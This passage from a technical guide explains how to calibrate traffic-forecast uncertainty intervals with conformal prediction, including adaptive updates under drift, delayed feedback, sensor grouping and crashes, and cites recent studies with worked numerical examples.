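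For most other forecasts, a builder should train a Gaussian version alongside the mixture. Only the last layer has to change, and in tests by Xiong and colleagues the Gaussian version achieved about four-fifths of the mixture's improvement over a single-value forecast. If the mixture doesn't clearly beat it at the locations and times where jams occur, the mixture's extra curves aren't helping the decision.

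## Calibrating intervals on held-out data

A model's raw intervals often cover fewer outcomes than they should. Conformal prediction corrects a trained model's intervals using its errors on data held out from training. The method works with any model and has a mathematical guarantee, but traffic data only partly meet the conditions for that guarantee.

### Split conformal prediction

The basic method, split conformal prediction, has four steps, shown here with invented speeds.

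1. Train the model on one part of the records and set the rest aside as a calibration set.
2. Forecast 99 cases from the calibration set and note the size of each error, ignoring its direction.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, say 7 mph, as the margin.
4. Add the margin to each new forecast and subtract it. A forecast of 54 mph gets a 90% interval of 47 to 61 mph.

If a new case arises in the same way as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors. With the margin set at the 90th error, the new error falls within it if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. This holds for any error distribution and any model, though a bad model gets a wide margin.

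With n errors and a permitted miss rate of α, the margin is the error whose rank is

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

Calibrating on held-out data guarantees that a new outcome falls inside its interval with a probability of at least 1 − α, provided the held-out and new cases are exchangeable. This means that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any pattern of errors. Independent cases from unchanging conditions are exchangeable. Errors on the training data are not exchangeable with new errors because the model was fitted to the training cases, so a margin based on training errors is usually too narrow. A margin based on August data may also fail in November if conditions change, so methods that keep updating the margin are needed.

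The 90% coverage is an average over all kinds of cases, so a single margin can still be far too narrow when traffic is changing. It is also an average over random draws of the calibration set, so the margin from an agency's own set can be somewhat too narrow or too wide.

### Margins that adapt to each forecast

A fixed margin makes every interval equally wide, which discards what a model knows about its own uncertainty. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) keeps that information by starting from a model's lower and upper quantiles and calibrating the distance by which outcomes miss them. The score for each calibration case is

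max(lower quantile − outcome, outcome − upper quantile).

If the raw interval is 40 to 60 mph, an outcome of 35 mph scores 5, because it is 5 mph outside. An outcome of 57 mph scores −3, because it is 3 mph inside the nearer end. With 99 scores, the 90th smallest is again the margin. If that margin is 2 mph, every interval grows by 2 mph at each end, so a raw interval of 62 to 66 becomes 60 to 68, and one of 20 to 60 becomes 18 to 62. A negative margin shrinks the intervals. *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces negative scores with zero, so its version can widen intervals but never narrow them.

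The correction changes the width of every interval by the same amount, so differences in width still depend on the network. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (2019) proves that the corrected intervals approach the narrowest ones with the right coverage in every condition if the estimated quantiles approach the true ones as the training data grow and some other assumptions hold. A builder can't usually verify those assumptions. If the network hasn't learned that rain makes a junction less predictable, calibration won't add extra width for rain.

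A model with a Gaussian output can use a different score, the error divided by the predicted standard deviation. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Chandra, Navneet and colleagues, 2026) uses this score for traffic. If calibration gives a multiple of 2.1, the interval is the forecast plus or minus 2.1 standard deviations, instead of the 1.64 that would be enough if the errors exactly followed the predicted Gaussian. That is 6.3 mph either way when the predicted standard deviation is 3 mph, and 16.8 mph when it is 8 mph.

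The guarantee holds for any score that the builder fixes before calibration. For a mixture, the score can be the negative of the forecast density at the outcome. The interval then contains all speeds whose density is above a calibrated cut-off, so it can have two separate parts, one for free flow and one for a jam.

For an ambulance's travel time or the length of a queue, only outcomes above the interval's upper end matter. The builder can use the outcome minus the predicted upper quantile as the score and take the 95th smallest of 99 scores. Adding that value to new upper-quantile predictions gives a calibrated 95% upper bound.

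### One margin for the city, for each sensor or for each group

Separate margins, like the corrections Wu and colleagues calculated for each sensor, can compensate for differences between locations that the model missed, but each margin is based on fewer errors.

A finite 90% margin needs at least 9 errors, because with 8 the formula gives rank 9 and there is no ninth error. A finite 95% margin needs at least 19, and a 99% margin at least 99. At these minimums, the margin is the largest error in the set.

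A group that meets the minimum can still have a poor margin. For independent errors, the table shows how much the true coverage of a nominal 90% margin varies by chance between calibration sets.

| Errors in the group | Margin | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that true coverage is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Largest error | 9 points | 13% |
| 19 | 18th smallest | 6.5 points | 8% |
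| 49 | 45th smallest | 4 points | 2% |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 3 points | Under 1% |
| 999 | 900th smallest | 1 point | Negligible |

If a 90% margin is set from 99 held-out forecast errors, its true coverage will usually be between 87% and 93%. A 99% margin set from the same errors has a one in 20 chance of a true miss rate above 3%, three times the claimed 1%.

Traffic errors are rarely independent, so the real variation is larger than independence would imply. Ninety-nine consecutive five-minute errors span about eight hours and could largely reflect one crash. A city with 2,000 sensors might calibrate its 8:00 forecasts on 60 weekday mornings.

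| Margin | Errors for each margin | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One for the city | 120,000 | Too narrow at difficult sensors, too wide at easy ones |
| One per sensor | 60 | Coverage varies by about 4 points even if mornings are independent |
| One per group of 50 similar sensors | 3,000 | Sensors within a group may still differ |

All three use data from the same 60 mornings. If five of those mornings had heavy snow, the city margin includes 10,000 errors from them, but these provide only five mornings' worth of evidence about snow.

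Grouping locations is usually the best compromise. Chandra and colleagues group locations by the mean, spread and skewness of their past errors, then calculate a margin for each group. This can put a tunnel and a bridge that are miles apart in the same group if they are equally hard to forecast. The past errors should come from data outside the calibration set, because otherwise the same random variation would affect both the groups and their margins.

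Kim and colleagues group by position instead, and use the overall margin for any group with too few errors. This keeps the margin finite, but leaves the small group without a guarantee of its own. Small groups often contain the unusual places that most need one.

A small group can also be calibrated with errors from similar groups. In *Self-Organized Conformal Prediction*, Berthier, Shokry and colleagues (2026) arrange cases on a grid so that neighbouring cells have similar inputs, and calibrate each cell with errors from the cells around it. This weakens the coverage guarantee by an amount that depends on how much the errors differ between cells. For 90% intervals, suppose half of a cell's calibration errors come from a neighbour, and the share of errors below any given size differs between the two cells by at most 10 percentage points. Coverage in the cell is then at least 90% minus half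 of 10 points, or 85%.

On ten non-traffic datasets, this method reduced the average gap between nominal and actual coverage across groups by 14.8% compared with a single margin, so most of the gap remained. The prediction sets grew by only 3.0% on average.

### Ambulance trips in Skåne

Abid, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) compared three of these options in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch*, using 20,738 ambulance trips from Sweden's Skåne region in 2020 and 2021. Their neural network forecast each travel time from information available at dispatch, including the route distance, the hour, the trip's priority and a stored estimate from Google. They trained it on 70% of the trips, calibrated on 15% and tested on the remaining 15%. The network's average error was 4.4 minutes.

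The first option was a single margin of 8.8 minutes for all trips, so a forecast of 36 minutes had a 90% interval of about 27 to 45 minutes. The second was a separate margin for each of the three priority levels, and the third was conformalized quantile regression.

| Method | Coverage, all trips | Coverage, longest quarter of trips | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| One margin | 89.1% | About 83% | 17.6 minutes |
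| One margin per priority | 89.0% | About 83% | 17.6 minutes |
| Conformalized quantiles | 90.5% | Between 88.9% and 91.6% | 20.8 minutes |

The range in the last row covers all four quarters of trips by distance. All three methods look acceptable on overall coverage, but the fixed margins were too wide for short trips and too narrow for long ones. Grouping by priority didn't help because errors grew with distance, and each priority level contained both long and short trips. Groups based on distance might have worked much better, but Abid and colleagues didn't test them. With about 3,100 calibration trips, each quarter would have had nearly 800.

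The even coverage is mostly due to the quantile model. Before conformal correction, its intervals already covered 89.7% of trips and averaged 20.4 minutes wide. The correction added less than a percentage point of coverage, but it was still a safeguard, because nobody could have known in advance that the raw quantiles would be so well calibrated.

Small groups can have too little data for separate calibration, as rare routes show. Abid and colleagues first tried a crude 95% range without a forecast, using the average of all trips plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. It covered 96.5% of trips overall but only 44.2% of those on routes with one to five recorded trips. The data contain 105 such trips, so a 15% calibration set would include about 16 of them. A separate margin calibrated on those trips would be finite but unreliable at the 90% level and infinite at the 95% level.

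The study's test is easier than real dispatch in two ways. First, its random split mixes trips from the same two years, which makes the calibration and test trips exchangeable by design, whereas a live service must calibrate on past trips to forecast future ones. Twenty such splits gave average coverage of 89.8% to 89.9%, as the theory predicts. Second, the researchers removed trips with an average speed below 5 km/h or above 150 km/h. Most of these were probably recording errors, but a dispatcher can't know a trip's average speed beforehand, and the filter would also have removed an ambulance that really was stuck.

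Seven in ten trips were routine, and half of all trips took more than 31 minutes, so the coverage results are weak evidence about a three-mile emergency run through a city. They also combine early and late arrivals, although a dispatcher cares mostly about the late ones. Travel times had a long upper tail, with 5% of trips over 70 minutes, so late arrivals may account for most of the misses.

### Why coverage in every condition is out of reach

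An operator would ideally want 90% coverage for each combination of junction, flow and weather. This is called conditional coverage, and no method can guarantee it exactly without assumptions about the data. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) restates the known result that any prediction sets with such a guarantee would have infinite expected size.

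Exact conditions don't repeat. If a morning has a flow of 1,482 vehicles an hour, a speed of 61.3 mph and 4.2 mm of rain, the calibration set contains no other morning with exactly those values. Using similar mornings instead requires assuming that they have similar errors. Without this assumption, errors at that exact combination could be of any size, so only an unlimited interval can guarantee coverage. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) explains that this result concerns inputs that vary continuously. The result doesn't rule out guarantees for a few categories that each occur many times.

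Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, therefore looked for achievable guarantees between coverage on average and coverage for each individual case. For example, if a builder fixes groups of cases in advance and calibrates each group separately, coverage is at least 90% in every group whose calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable. For traffic, each group could pair a set of similar sensors with one of the regimes defined earlier from information available when the forecast is issued, such as steady free flow or an approaching queue.

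Within a group, the coverage guarantee still holds only on average. A margin for "at-risk mornings near on-ramps" can cover 93% of dry mornings and 78% of wet ones. Splitting the group by weather would fix that, but would leave fewer held-out errors for setting each margin. The builder has to decide which differences matter enough to the traffic-control decision to justify smaller groups.

Some groups overlap. A sensor may be both on a bridge and in the at-risk group, and an agency may want 90% coverage in each group. The simplest solution is to calculate both margins and use the larger. This can only raise coverage in either group, but it makes the intervals wider.

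A guarantee for groups within the data covers only groups defined in advance. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (2026) states this limit for its own guarantee and says that unknown or newly emerging groups need separate methods to discover and audit them. In a city, such a group might be the streets around a new warehouse, where lorries have changed the traffic.

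### What neighbouring sensors have in common

Forecast intervals for sensors along the same road tend to miss together, and coverage at each sensor doesn't reveal this. Suppose 20 sensors on one freeway each have exactly 90% coverage. If their misses are independent, about two intervals miss at a typical moment, and all 20 almost never miss at once. If the misses come from crashes that upset every forecast on the road, all 20 might miss together 10% of the time, which an operator would find far harder to manage.

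Correlation also makes exchangeability harder to assume. Guo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into Non-Exchangeability for Conformal Prediction in Graph-Structured Multivariate Time Series*, point out that each sensor's readings can be exchangeable even when snapshots of the whole network are not.

But correlation is also useful. If forecasts at the next sensor downstream have been badly wrong for ten minutes, the interval at this sensor should be wider. Several recent methods look for such warning signs using the road graph or connections learned from the data.

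*Relational Conformal Prediction for Correlated Time Series* (2025) presents CoREL, which trains a second network to predict the quantiles of a sensor's next error from the recent errors of related sensors. Guo and colleagues' method, SCALE, splits the errors into a smooth part that neighbouring sensors share and a local part that differs between them. If three adjacent sensors have errors of 9, 10 and 14 mph, the shared part is about 11 mph, and the local part is each sensor's difference from that. SCALE predicts the error quantiles from both parts, and the shared part controls how much weight the local part gets.

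The table shows results for forecasts five minutes ahead on Californian freeways, with a 90% target. Each cell gives coverage and average width.

| Dataset | Split conformal | CoREL | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA (speed, mph) | 89.5%, 9.5 | 90.3%, 9.2 | 89.1%, 8.9 |
| PEMS04 (flow, vehicles) | 90.6%, 78.8 | 90.6%, 68.9 | 90.1%, 67.6 |
| PEMS07 (flow, vehicles) | 89.5%, 73.9 | 89.9%, 69.6 | 90.2%, 66.3 |
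| PEMS08 (flow, vehicles) | 90.0%, 56.3 | 89.9%, 52.3 | 91.0%, 49.4 |

Split conformal prediction achieved close to 90% coverage on all four datasets despite the correlation, so an agency that needs only correct average coverage can use this simple method. SCALE's intervals were 6% to 14% narrower than those from split conformal prediction and 2% to 5% narrower than CoREL's.

The misses also became smaller, which matters more for safety. Guo and colleagues report the Winkler score, which for a 90% interval is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. On METR-LA, the score fell from 16.8 with split conformal prediction to 14.3 with SCALE. Subtracting the widths shows that the average miss was about 3.5 mph with split conformal prediction and 2.5 mph with SCALE.

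Most of this improvement doesn't depend on the graph. When the researchers removed the step that separates shared errors from local ones, SCALE kept 71% to 85% of its gain in Winkler score over split conformal prediction. That version still used the time of day, the day of the week and the smooth history of errors at each sensor. A builder with limited time should probably start with this version and add the graph later.

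SCALE's guarantee assumes that the local errors are exchangeable once the shared ones are known. If this is only roughly true, coverage can fall below 90% by an amount that depends on how well the method separates shared from local errors and how much correlation remains in the local ones. An agency can't easily measure either quantity, so the test results are better evidence than the theorem. Those results, however, are averages over all sensors and conditions, and they cover a much shorter horizon than most control decisions need.

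#### Covering several sensors at once

Some decisions require the forecasts at several sensors to be correct at the same time. *Topology-Aware Conformal Prediction for Stream Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calibrates one joint region for all the sensors on a road. Its score is higher for combinations of errors that are unusual for that road. Suppose the errors at two neighbouring sensors each have a standard deviation of 5 vehicles and a correlation of 0.8. The score is 1.1 if both forecasts are 5 vehicles too low, but 10 if one is 5 too low and the other 5 too high, because their errors are rarely in opposite directions.

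Calculating this score requires the covariance between every pair of sensors. For 12 sensors, there are 78 values to estimate, including each sensor's own variance, and 100 calibration cases are too few to estimate them well. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine the measured covariances with a two-parameter model in which correlation fades with distance along the road.

A test of the method STACI used flows from 12 sensors on a northbound Californian freeway. With measured covariances alone, prediction regions meant to cover 95% of outcomes covered less than 87%. Adding the road model raised coverage above 95%, even with only 100 calibration cases.

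The road model comes from the study of rivers, where water carries effects downstream. It assumes no correlation between two branches that join, because neither flows into the other. On a road, a queue at the junction can back up into both branches. Ignoring the resulting correlation didn't matter much on a single freeway but could matter in a city. The strongest version of STACI's guarantee also assumes that errors at different times are independent and that the underlying forecasts are accurate. Neither assumption is safe when traffic breaks down.

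For a fixed route, the builder can apply split conformal prediction directly to errors in total travel time, which already reflect the correlation between links.

### Roads without sensors

Most city streets have no sensor, so there are no past forecast errors from which to calculate a margin. Developers can imitate this situation by withholding the readings from some existing sensors, forecasting at those locations and comparing the intervals with the withheld readings.

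In *OmniST*, Vashishtha (2026) calibrated forecast intervals for air quality, weather and freeway traffic. OmniST is a network that identifies each location by its coordinates and uses data from the nearest available sensors, so it can make forecasts for places that were not in its training data. Vashishtha based one conformal margin on errors at the training sensors and applied it to the new places as well.

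With a 90% coverage target, OmniST's intervals covered 91.5% of speeds at left-out sensors in a Los Angeles network of 228 sensors, and 92.1% in a Bay Area network of 325. Intervals based on copying the nearest sensor covered 88.7% and 87.0%. In the Bay Area, OmniST's coverage stayed at at least 92% when half of the training sensors were missing.

However, coverage at individual left-out sensors ranged from 73% to 98%. Vashishtha then grouped locations by their distance from the nearest training sensor and gave each group its own margin. Coverage in the worst group rose from 80% to 86%, still below the target. Its interval widened from 42.1 to 51.5 (presumably mph, the usual unit for these data), which is wide enough to include both free-flowing and jammed traffic.

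OmniST's guarantee assumes that errors at training sensors and at new places are exchangeable. Vashishtha argues that they are, because the network applies the same rules to every location. But a network can do that and still fit the places it trained on better than others. Calibrating on sensors left out of training would be safer.

*Metropolis-Scale Resilient and Trustworthy Traffic Flow Inference Using Multi-Source Data* reports a test on city streets in Madrid, covering 26,166 road segments, of which 2,371 have sensors. The researchers hid 60% of the sensors at random and estimated the traffic volume there from the other 949 sensors and from the speeds and counts of vehicles that report their positions to the navigation company TomTom. They repeated this with five random selections. The table shows the results for 95% intervals, with forecasts up to an hour ahead.

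| Task | Coverage | Average width (vehicles) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast at a visible sensor | 96% | 82.5 |
| Estimate current volume at a hidden sensor | 93% | 120.6 |
| Forecast at a hidden sensor | 92% | 122.5 |

Hiding a sensor made the forecast interval 48% wider, but coverage was still 3 percentage points below target. Most of the uncertainty at hidden sensors came from not knowing the current volume, so forecasting an hour ahead added very little. Without the vehicle counts from the position data, the average error in estimating current volume rose by 38.5%.

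These intervals come from a Gaussian output with 30 dropout runs and have no conformal step, so their coverage is not guaranteed. It depends on how well a Gaussian fits the outcomes and how well the dropout runs capture the model's uncertainty. DeepSTUQ covered 95% of outcomes on freeways, but an adapted version covered only 81% when forecasting at Madrid's hidden sensors. Good coverage at monitored locations is therefore weak evidence of good coverage at unmonitored ones. Calibrating a margin on some of the hidden sensors would probably close the 3-point coverage gap in the Madrid model, at least on average.

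Calibration on held-out sensors would apply only to streets like those with sensors. The 23,795 street segments in Madrid without sensors have no readings to check the intervals against. Cities tend to put sensors on busy roads and at important junctions rather than at random. Errors from a main avenue aren't exchangeable with errors from a side street, so holding out more avenue sensors wouldn't calibrate the intervals for side streets.

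An agency could solve this by placing temporary counters on a random sample of unmonitored streets. One randomly chosen error from each of 19 streets is enough for a finite 95% margin, though 99 streets would give a much steadier one. Extra readings from the same street add little, because the margin must account for differences between streets.

The model's uncertainty can also guide where to install permanent sensors. In a simulated expansion of Madrid's network, placing new sensors where the model was least certain reached a given accuracy with about 400 sensors. Reaching the same accuracy took about 500 when sensors were placed on the roads that lie on the largest number of shortest paths, and about 700 when they were placed at random.

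## Keeping coverage when traffic changes

A margin calculated from last season's errors works only if this season's errors are similar. In *CONTINA*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) calibrated 90% intervals for bike hire in New York on December data and then left the margin fixed. The intervals covered 89.2% of outcomes in January but only 82.9% in April. In the worst region of the city, coverage fell from 84.3% to 69.1%.

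### Drift, steps and shocks

Traffic drifts slowly over weeks or months as the weather, daylight and school terms change. Last month's forecast errors are still a good guide to next week's, so an operator can maintain coverage by replacing old errors in the calibration data with new ones.

A new signal plan, a toll or a lane closed for six months of roadworks can cause a lasting step, a change in traffic that happens from one day to the next and then persists. Forecast errors from before the step can suddenly become misleading, and by different amounts in different places. In January 2025, New York began charging most cars $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes*, cite early evidence that speeds in the centre rose by about 15%. They estimate that overall travel fell by nearly 10% inside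 the zone and rose by less than 2% outside it, so a single correction for the whole city would have been wrong on both sides of the boundary.

A brief shock, such as a crash, may be over before the system has scored enough forecasts to adjust to it. A margin based on recent errors is too narrow when the crash happens and too wide after the road clears. To set a better one, the operator needs a report of the crash and forecast errors from similar crashes. A football match also disrupts traffic briefly, but its date is known, so the operator can prepare a margin in advance.

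### The ACI update

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced ACI for data that change in unknown ways. The method keeps a working error rate, a(t), and uses it in place of the target rate when it picks the margin from the stored errors. After each outcome, the rate changes by a small step:

a(t+1) = a(t) + g(a − miss),

where a is the target of 0.10, g is the step size, and miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. With g = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss. The table follows five outcomes at a sensor with 999 stored errors.

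| Outcome | Working error rate afterwards | Next margin |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 900th smallest error |
| Miss | 0.091 | 909th |
| Miss | 0.082 | 918th |
| Hit | 0.083 | 917th |
| Hit | 0.084 | 916th |
| Miss | 0.075 | 925th |

If the 900th error is 7 mph and the 909th is 7.2 mph, the first miss hardly changes the interval. Starting from 0.100, the rate falls below zero after 12 misses in a row, and the interval becomes infinitely wide. A larger step makes the intervals adapt faster, but also makes them swing between too wide and too narrow. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their tests on share prices.

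### What the guarantee allows

ACI's guarantee requires no assumptions about the traffic or the model. After T outcomes, the share of misses differs from 10% by at most (0.9 + g) / (g × T), which is 91/T when g is 0.01. The miss rate must be between 0.9% and 19.1% after 1,000 outcomes, and between 9.1% and 10.9% after 10,000. A sensor with a forecast every five minutes takes 35 days to reach 10,000 outcomes.

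This guarantee applies only to average coverage over the long run. Intervals that included every possible value 90% of the time and were empty the other 10% would satisfy it.

The misses can also all fall in the hour that matters. Suppose a model makes 120 forecasts a day, 12 of them for the rush hour from 7:30 to 8:30. Its error is always 45 mph in the rush hour and 3 mph at other times. The stored errors come from earlier days with the same pattern, so 10% of them are 45 mph. The margin is then 3 mph while the working rate is above 0.10 and 45 mph when it is below. If ACI starts one morning at 0.10 and learns each outcome at once, it settles into this cycle by the second morning:

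| Time | Working error rate | Margin | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:30 | 0.200 | 3 mph | Six misses |
| 8:00 | 0.146 | 3 mph | Six more misses |
| 8:30 | 0.092 | 45 mph | 108 hits |
| 7:30 next day | 0.200 | 3 mph | The cycle repeats |

Coverage is exactly 90% over each day but zero during every rush hour. The interval widens only at 8:30, when the jam is over, and stays wide for about 40 minutes. A separate working rate for the rush hour would raise coverage there to about 90%, because the long run of hits later in the day could no longer offset the morning's misses.

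### Waiting for the outcome

A system can't score a 60-minute forecast until an hour after issuing it. If traffic breaks down at 8:00 and the forecast issued at 7:00 misses, the system has already issued its forecasts for 8:05 to 8:55. The first forecast it can adjust in response is the one for 9:00.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026) show in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* that a simple version of the delayed update splits into separate sequences. With five-minute steps and a 60-minute horizon, there are 12 sequences, each updated once an hour. Twelve misses in a row lower each working rate by only 0.009. Each sequence receives only a twelfth of the outcomes, so applying the 91/T bound to each one gives 1,092/T overall. Guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target then takes more than a year of round-the-clock forecasts, instead of about a month.

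The alternative is a single correction that is updated as late scores arrive. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) applies this kind of update directly to the margin and proves that a delay of 12 steps adds only 12/T to its bound. But the correction keeps growing after the traffic has recovered. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns of such overshoot, which happens because the system issues several forecasts before the effect of an update shows up in the scores.

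A late score is more useful the longer the errors persist. El Halabi and Brandt divide the scoring delay by how long the errors last. If winter weather enlarges errors for weeks, an hour's delay hardly matters. If a stalled lorry disturbs traffic for 20 minutes, the ratio is 3 and the score comes too late. In their simulations, the ratio predicted performance well when errors faded steadily, but less well when the process switched between hidden states, which is more like a breakdown. An operator can get an earlier warning from the same model's five-minute forecasts, since a run of misses there is a reason to distrust the 60-minute forecast before anyone can score it.

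### CONTINA in New York and Chicago

Yang and colleagues' method, CONTINA, gives each region of a city its own working error rate and applies conformalized quantile regression using that region's stored errors. Every hour it adds the newest error, drops the oldest and updates the working rate. It uses a smaller step size for these updates where recent outcomes have deviated most from the target, which keeps the intervals steadier.

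They tested it on four datasets of hourly demand for bikes and taxis, each with between 171 and 263 regions. They trained four different networks on data from January to November, calibrated them on December, and forecast one hour ahead from January to April. The table gives averages over the networks and months for a 90% target. Each cell shows overall coverage, coverage in the worst region, and average interval length. Lengths are in scaled units and are comparable only within a row. QuanTraffic is the method described earlier that applies a fixed correction to each location. DtACI, from *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), combines ACI updates made with several step sizes.

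| Dataset | QuanTraffic | DtACI | CONTINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York bikes | 91.1%, 83.6%, 0.310 | 89.5%, 87.1%, 0.327 | 89.8%, 89.2%, 0.303 |
| New York taxis | 81.9%, 56.3%, 0.303 | 90.0%, 86.8%, about 0.28 | 89.8%, 89.3%, 0.246 |
| Chicago bikes | 86.8%, 76.7%, 0.640 | 89.7%, 86.9%, 0.776 | 89.8%, 89.2%, 0.649 |
| Chicago taxis | 89.4%, 86.0%, 0.247 | 90.0%, 87.1%, 0.281 | 89.8%, 89.3%, 0.238 |

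Most of the protection comes from the ACI update itself. On New York bikes in April, ordinary ACI covered 88.8% of outcomes in its worst region, compared with 89.2% for CONTINA. CONTINA's main advantage is that its intervals are shorter than ordinary ACI's, by about 10% on the same dataset in February. This is probably due to the quantiles, because they also shortened the intervals when the margin was fixed.

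Yang and colleagues' proof that CONTINA's coverage approaches 90% at a rate proportional to 1/T is invalid. They add up the changes in a region's step size as if the step could only shrink, but it can also grow. An agency that wants a proven guarantee for each region can use ordinary ACI with a fixed step in each one.

The test was also an easier problem than most traffic control involves. With hourly data and a one-hour horizon, each outcome arrives before the next forecast. Demand for bikes and taxis may behave differently from road speed, which can collapse within minutes. The published coverage combines all hours of the day, so it can't rule out the rush-hour pattern in the constructed example.

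### Rolling windows, separate updates and retraining

Rolling recalibration recalculates the margin from a window of recent errors. It suits slow drift, but adjusts to a sudden change only as fast as new errors replace old ones. Suppose the window holds 60 mornings, errors follow a bell curve, and a new signal plan doubles their size. Coverage of a 90% interval immediately drops to 59%. It recovers to 71% after 15 mornings and 81% after 30, but returns to 90% only after 60, when all the old errors have left the window. A shorter window recovers sooner but gives a less stable margin.

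Vashishtha combined a rolling window with ACI on air-quality data from Delhi. A fixed margin covered 76% of outcomes over the test year and only 50% late in the year. The combination raised coverage to 89% over the year and 96% late in the year, with wider intervals. The 96% is well above the 90% target, so the late-year intervals were wider than necessary.

Separate updates can keep good coverage at easy places or hours from masking poor coverage at difficult ones. Chandra and colleagues run one ACI update for each group of locations with similar errors. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives more weight to past errors from similar conditions instead of using fixed groups, and adjusts a single working rate to follow changes over time.

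Using a separate update for each regime slows learning. A rush-hour update that receives 12 outcomes each weekday needs 9,100 outcomes, or about three years, before the bound guarantees a miss rate within one percentage point of the target. Raising the step to 0.05 cuts this to 1,900 outcomes, or about seven months, but three misses in a row then make the interval infinitely wide. Separate updates also cannot restore a jam that the model's forecast leaves out, as the tests on transitions showed.

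Retraining is necessary when the forecast itself has become wrong. In *EvoST*, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2026) reused neural networks trained five years earlier to forecast flow on Californian freeways. Even after a correction to the outputs, their average error was 17.7% higher than that of networks trained in the target year. Updating only the parameters specific to each sensor cut the gap to 2.5%, and retraining every parameter on the same recent data did only slightly better. For another architecture, the partial update closed only 67% of the gap. The best way of updating also varies by place. *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic* (2026) compares 13 methods over two decades of data, and a different method came first in each of the two districts studied in most detail.

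These retraining results are for single-number forecasts, so they don't show how well intervals would keep their coverage. A retrained model also needs a new margin, because the stored errors came from the old model. The builder can run the new model on recent data held out from its training and replace the stored errors with the new ones.

Some step changes in traffic require only shifting the forecast interval while the model is retrained. Suppose a forecast of 30 mph has a 90% interval of 25 to 35 mph, and a toll raises the average speed to 34.5 mph without changing the spread. A system that uses only the size of past errors keeps the interval centered on 30 mph, so it has to widen the interval to about 17 mph to maintain 90% coverage. If the system also records the direction of each error, as El Halabi and Brandt do, it can move the interval to 29.5 to 39.5 mph and keep the width at 10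 mph.

### When control changes the traffic

A forecast that influences traffic also changes the outcome used to score it. Suppose a model's 90% interval for a queue is 50 to 70 vehicles, an operator diverts traffic in response, and the queue reaches only 25. ACI counts this as a miss, even though the queue might have been within the interval without the diversion.

A model retrained on records of diverted traffic can underestimate the risk of a queue spilling back. If it does, the operator stops diverting traffic and the next queue spills back.

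ACI's guarantee still holds under this feedback because it applies to any sequence of outcomes, but it then covers traffic under control, not the traffic the operator was trying to prevent. Control may also make the bound rise and fall in a cycle. When the upper bound on the queue is high, the operator diverts traffic, and the short queue that follows counts as a hit, which lowers the bound. After enough hits, the operator stops diverting traffic, and a long queue causes a miss, which raises the bound again.

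To avoid this, the system should record every action, take the planned action as an input, and store errors separately for each type of action. There is some evidence from Tokyo's expressways that such inputs help. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Transportation*, added data on lane restrictions and closures to a forecasting network's inputs. Its average error during restrictions was 14% lower than without those data, but still 44% higher than in normal traffic. The restrictions were not responses to the network's own forecasts, so this tests only part of the problem.

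A simulator can test how control based on a forecast affects the traffic being forecast. Chandra and colleagues trained a signal controller on a simulated grid of 16 junctions and found that breaches of its safety limits depended on the controller itself. They measured the breaches under the trained controller, updated their safety threshold and checked again. The process settled after two or three rounds. A developer could calibrate a forecast in the same way, collecting new forecast errors after each change to the control.

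### Forecasts during crashes

Crashes are rare in most training data. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Guided Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting*, explain that a model trained on a mixture of normal and disturbed traffic learns a compromise between the two, so its forecasts smooth over the sudden drop after a crash.

The Tokyo study also measured forecast errors during accidents in Tokyo and in two Californian networks. The table shows average errors in each dataset's own units, for forecasts up to an hour ahead in Tokyo and three hours ahead in California.

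| Network | Normal traffic | Accidents, model with accident data | Accidents, model without accident data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 6.37 | 8.98 | 10.97 |
| San Diego | 16.75 | 22.36 | 23.27 |
| Bay Area | 19.82 | 26.95 | 28.17 |

Even with accident data, errors were 33% to 41% larger during accidents. The data cut the error by 18% in Tokyo but by only about 4% in California. Fan and colleagues found a similarly modest gain on Californian freeways in 2023. Their model, which uses the type and location of each new incident, had errors about 5% lower than the best of 12 other models.

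Neither study reports coverage. As a rough guide, if errors follow a bell curve and grow by 41%, a margin that covers 90% of outcomes in normal traffic covers about 76%. Without accident data, errors in Tokyo grew by 72%, which would reduce coverage to 66%. Real coverage could be lower at the sensors just upstream of a crash, where speeds fall the most.

Percentage errors can hide larger errors during incidents. *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction* (2026) reports a relative error of 6.45% during incidents and 9.67% overall, but cautions that this doesn't mean forecasts are better during incidents. The percentage may be lower because trips take longer during incidents. An error of 3 minutes is 10% of a 30-minute trip, while an error of 4 minutes is about 7% of a 60-minute trip.

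### Widen, recalibrate, retrain or withdraw

The right response depends on what has changed and on whether the forecast can still separate the available actions.

| What the operator knows | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
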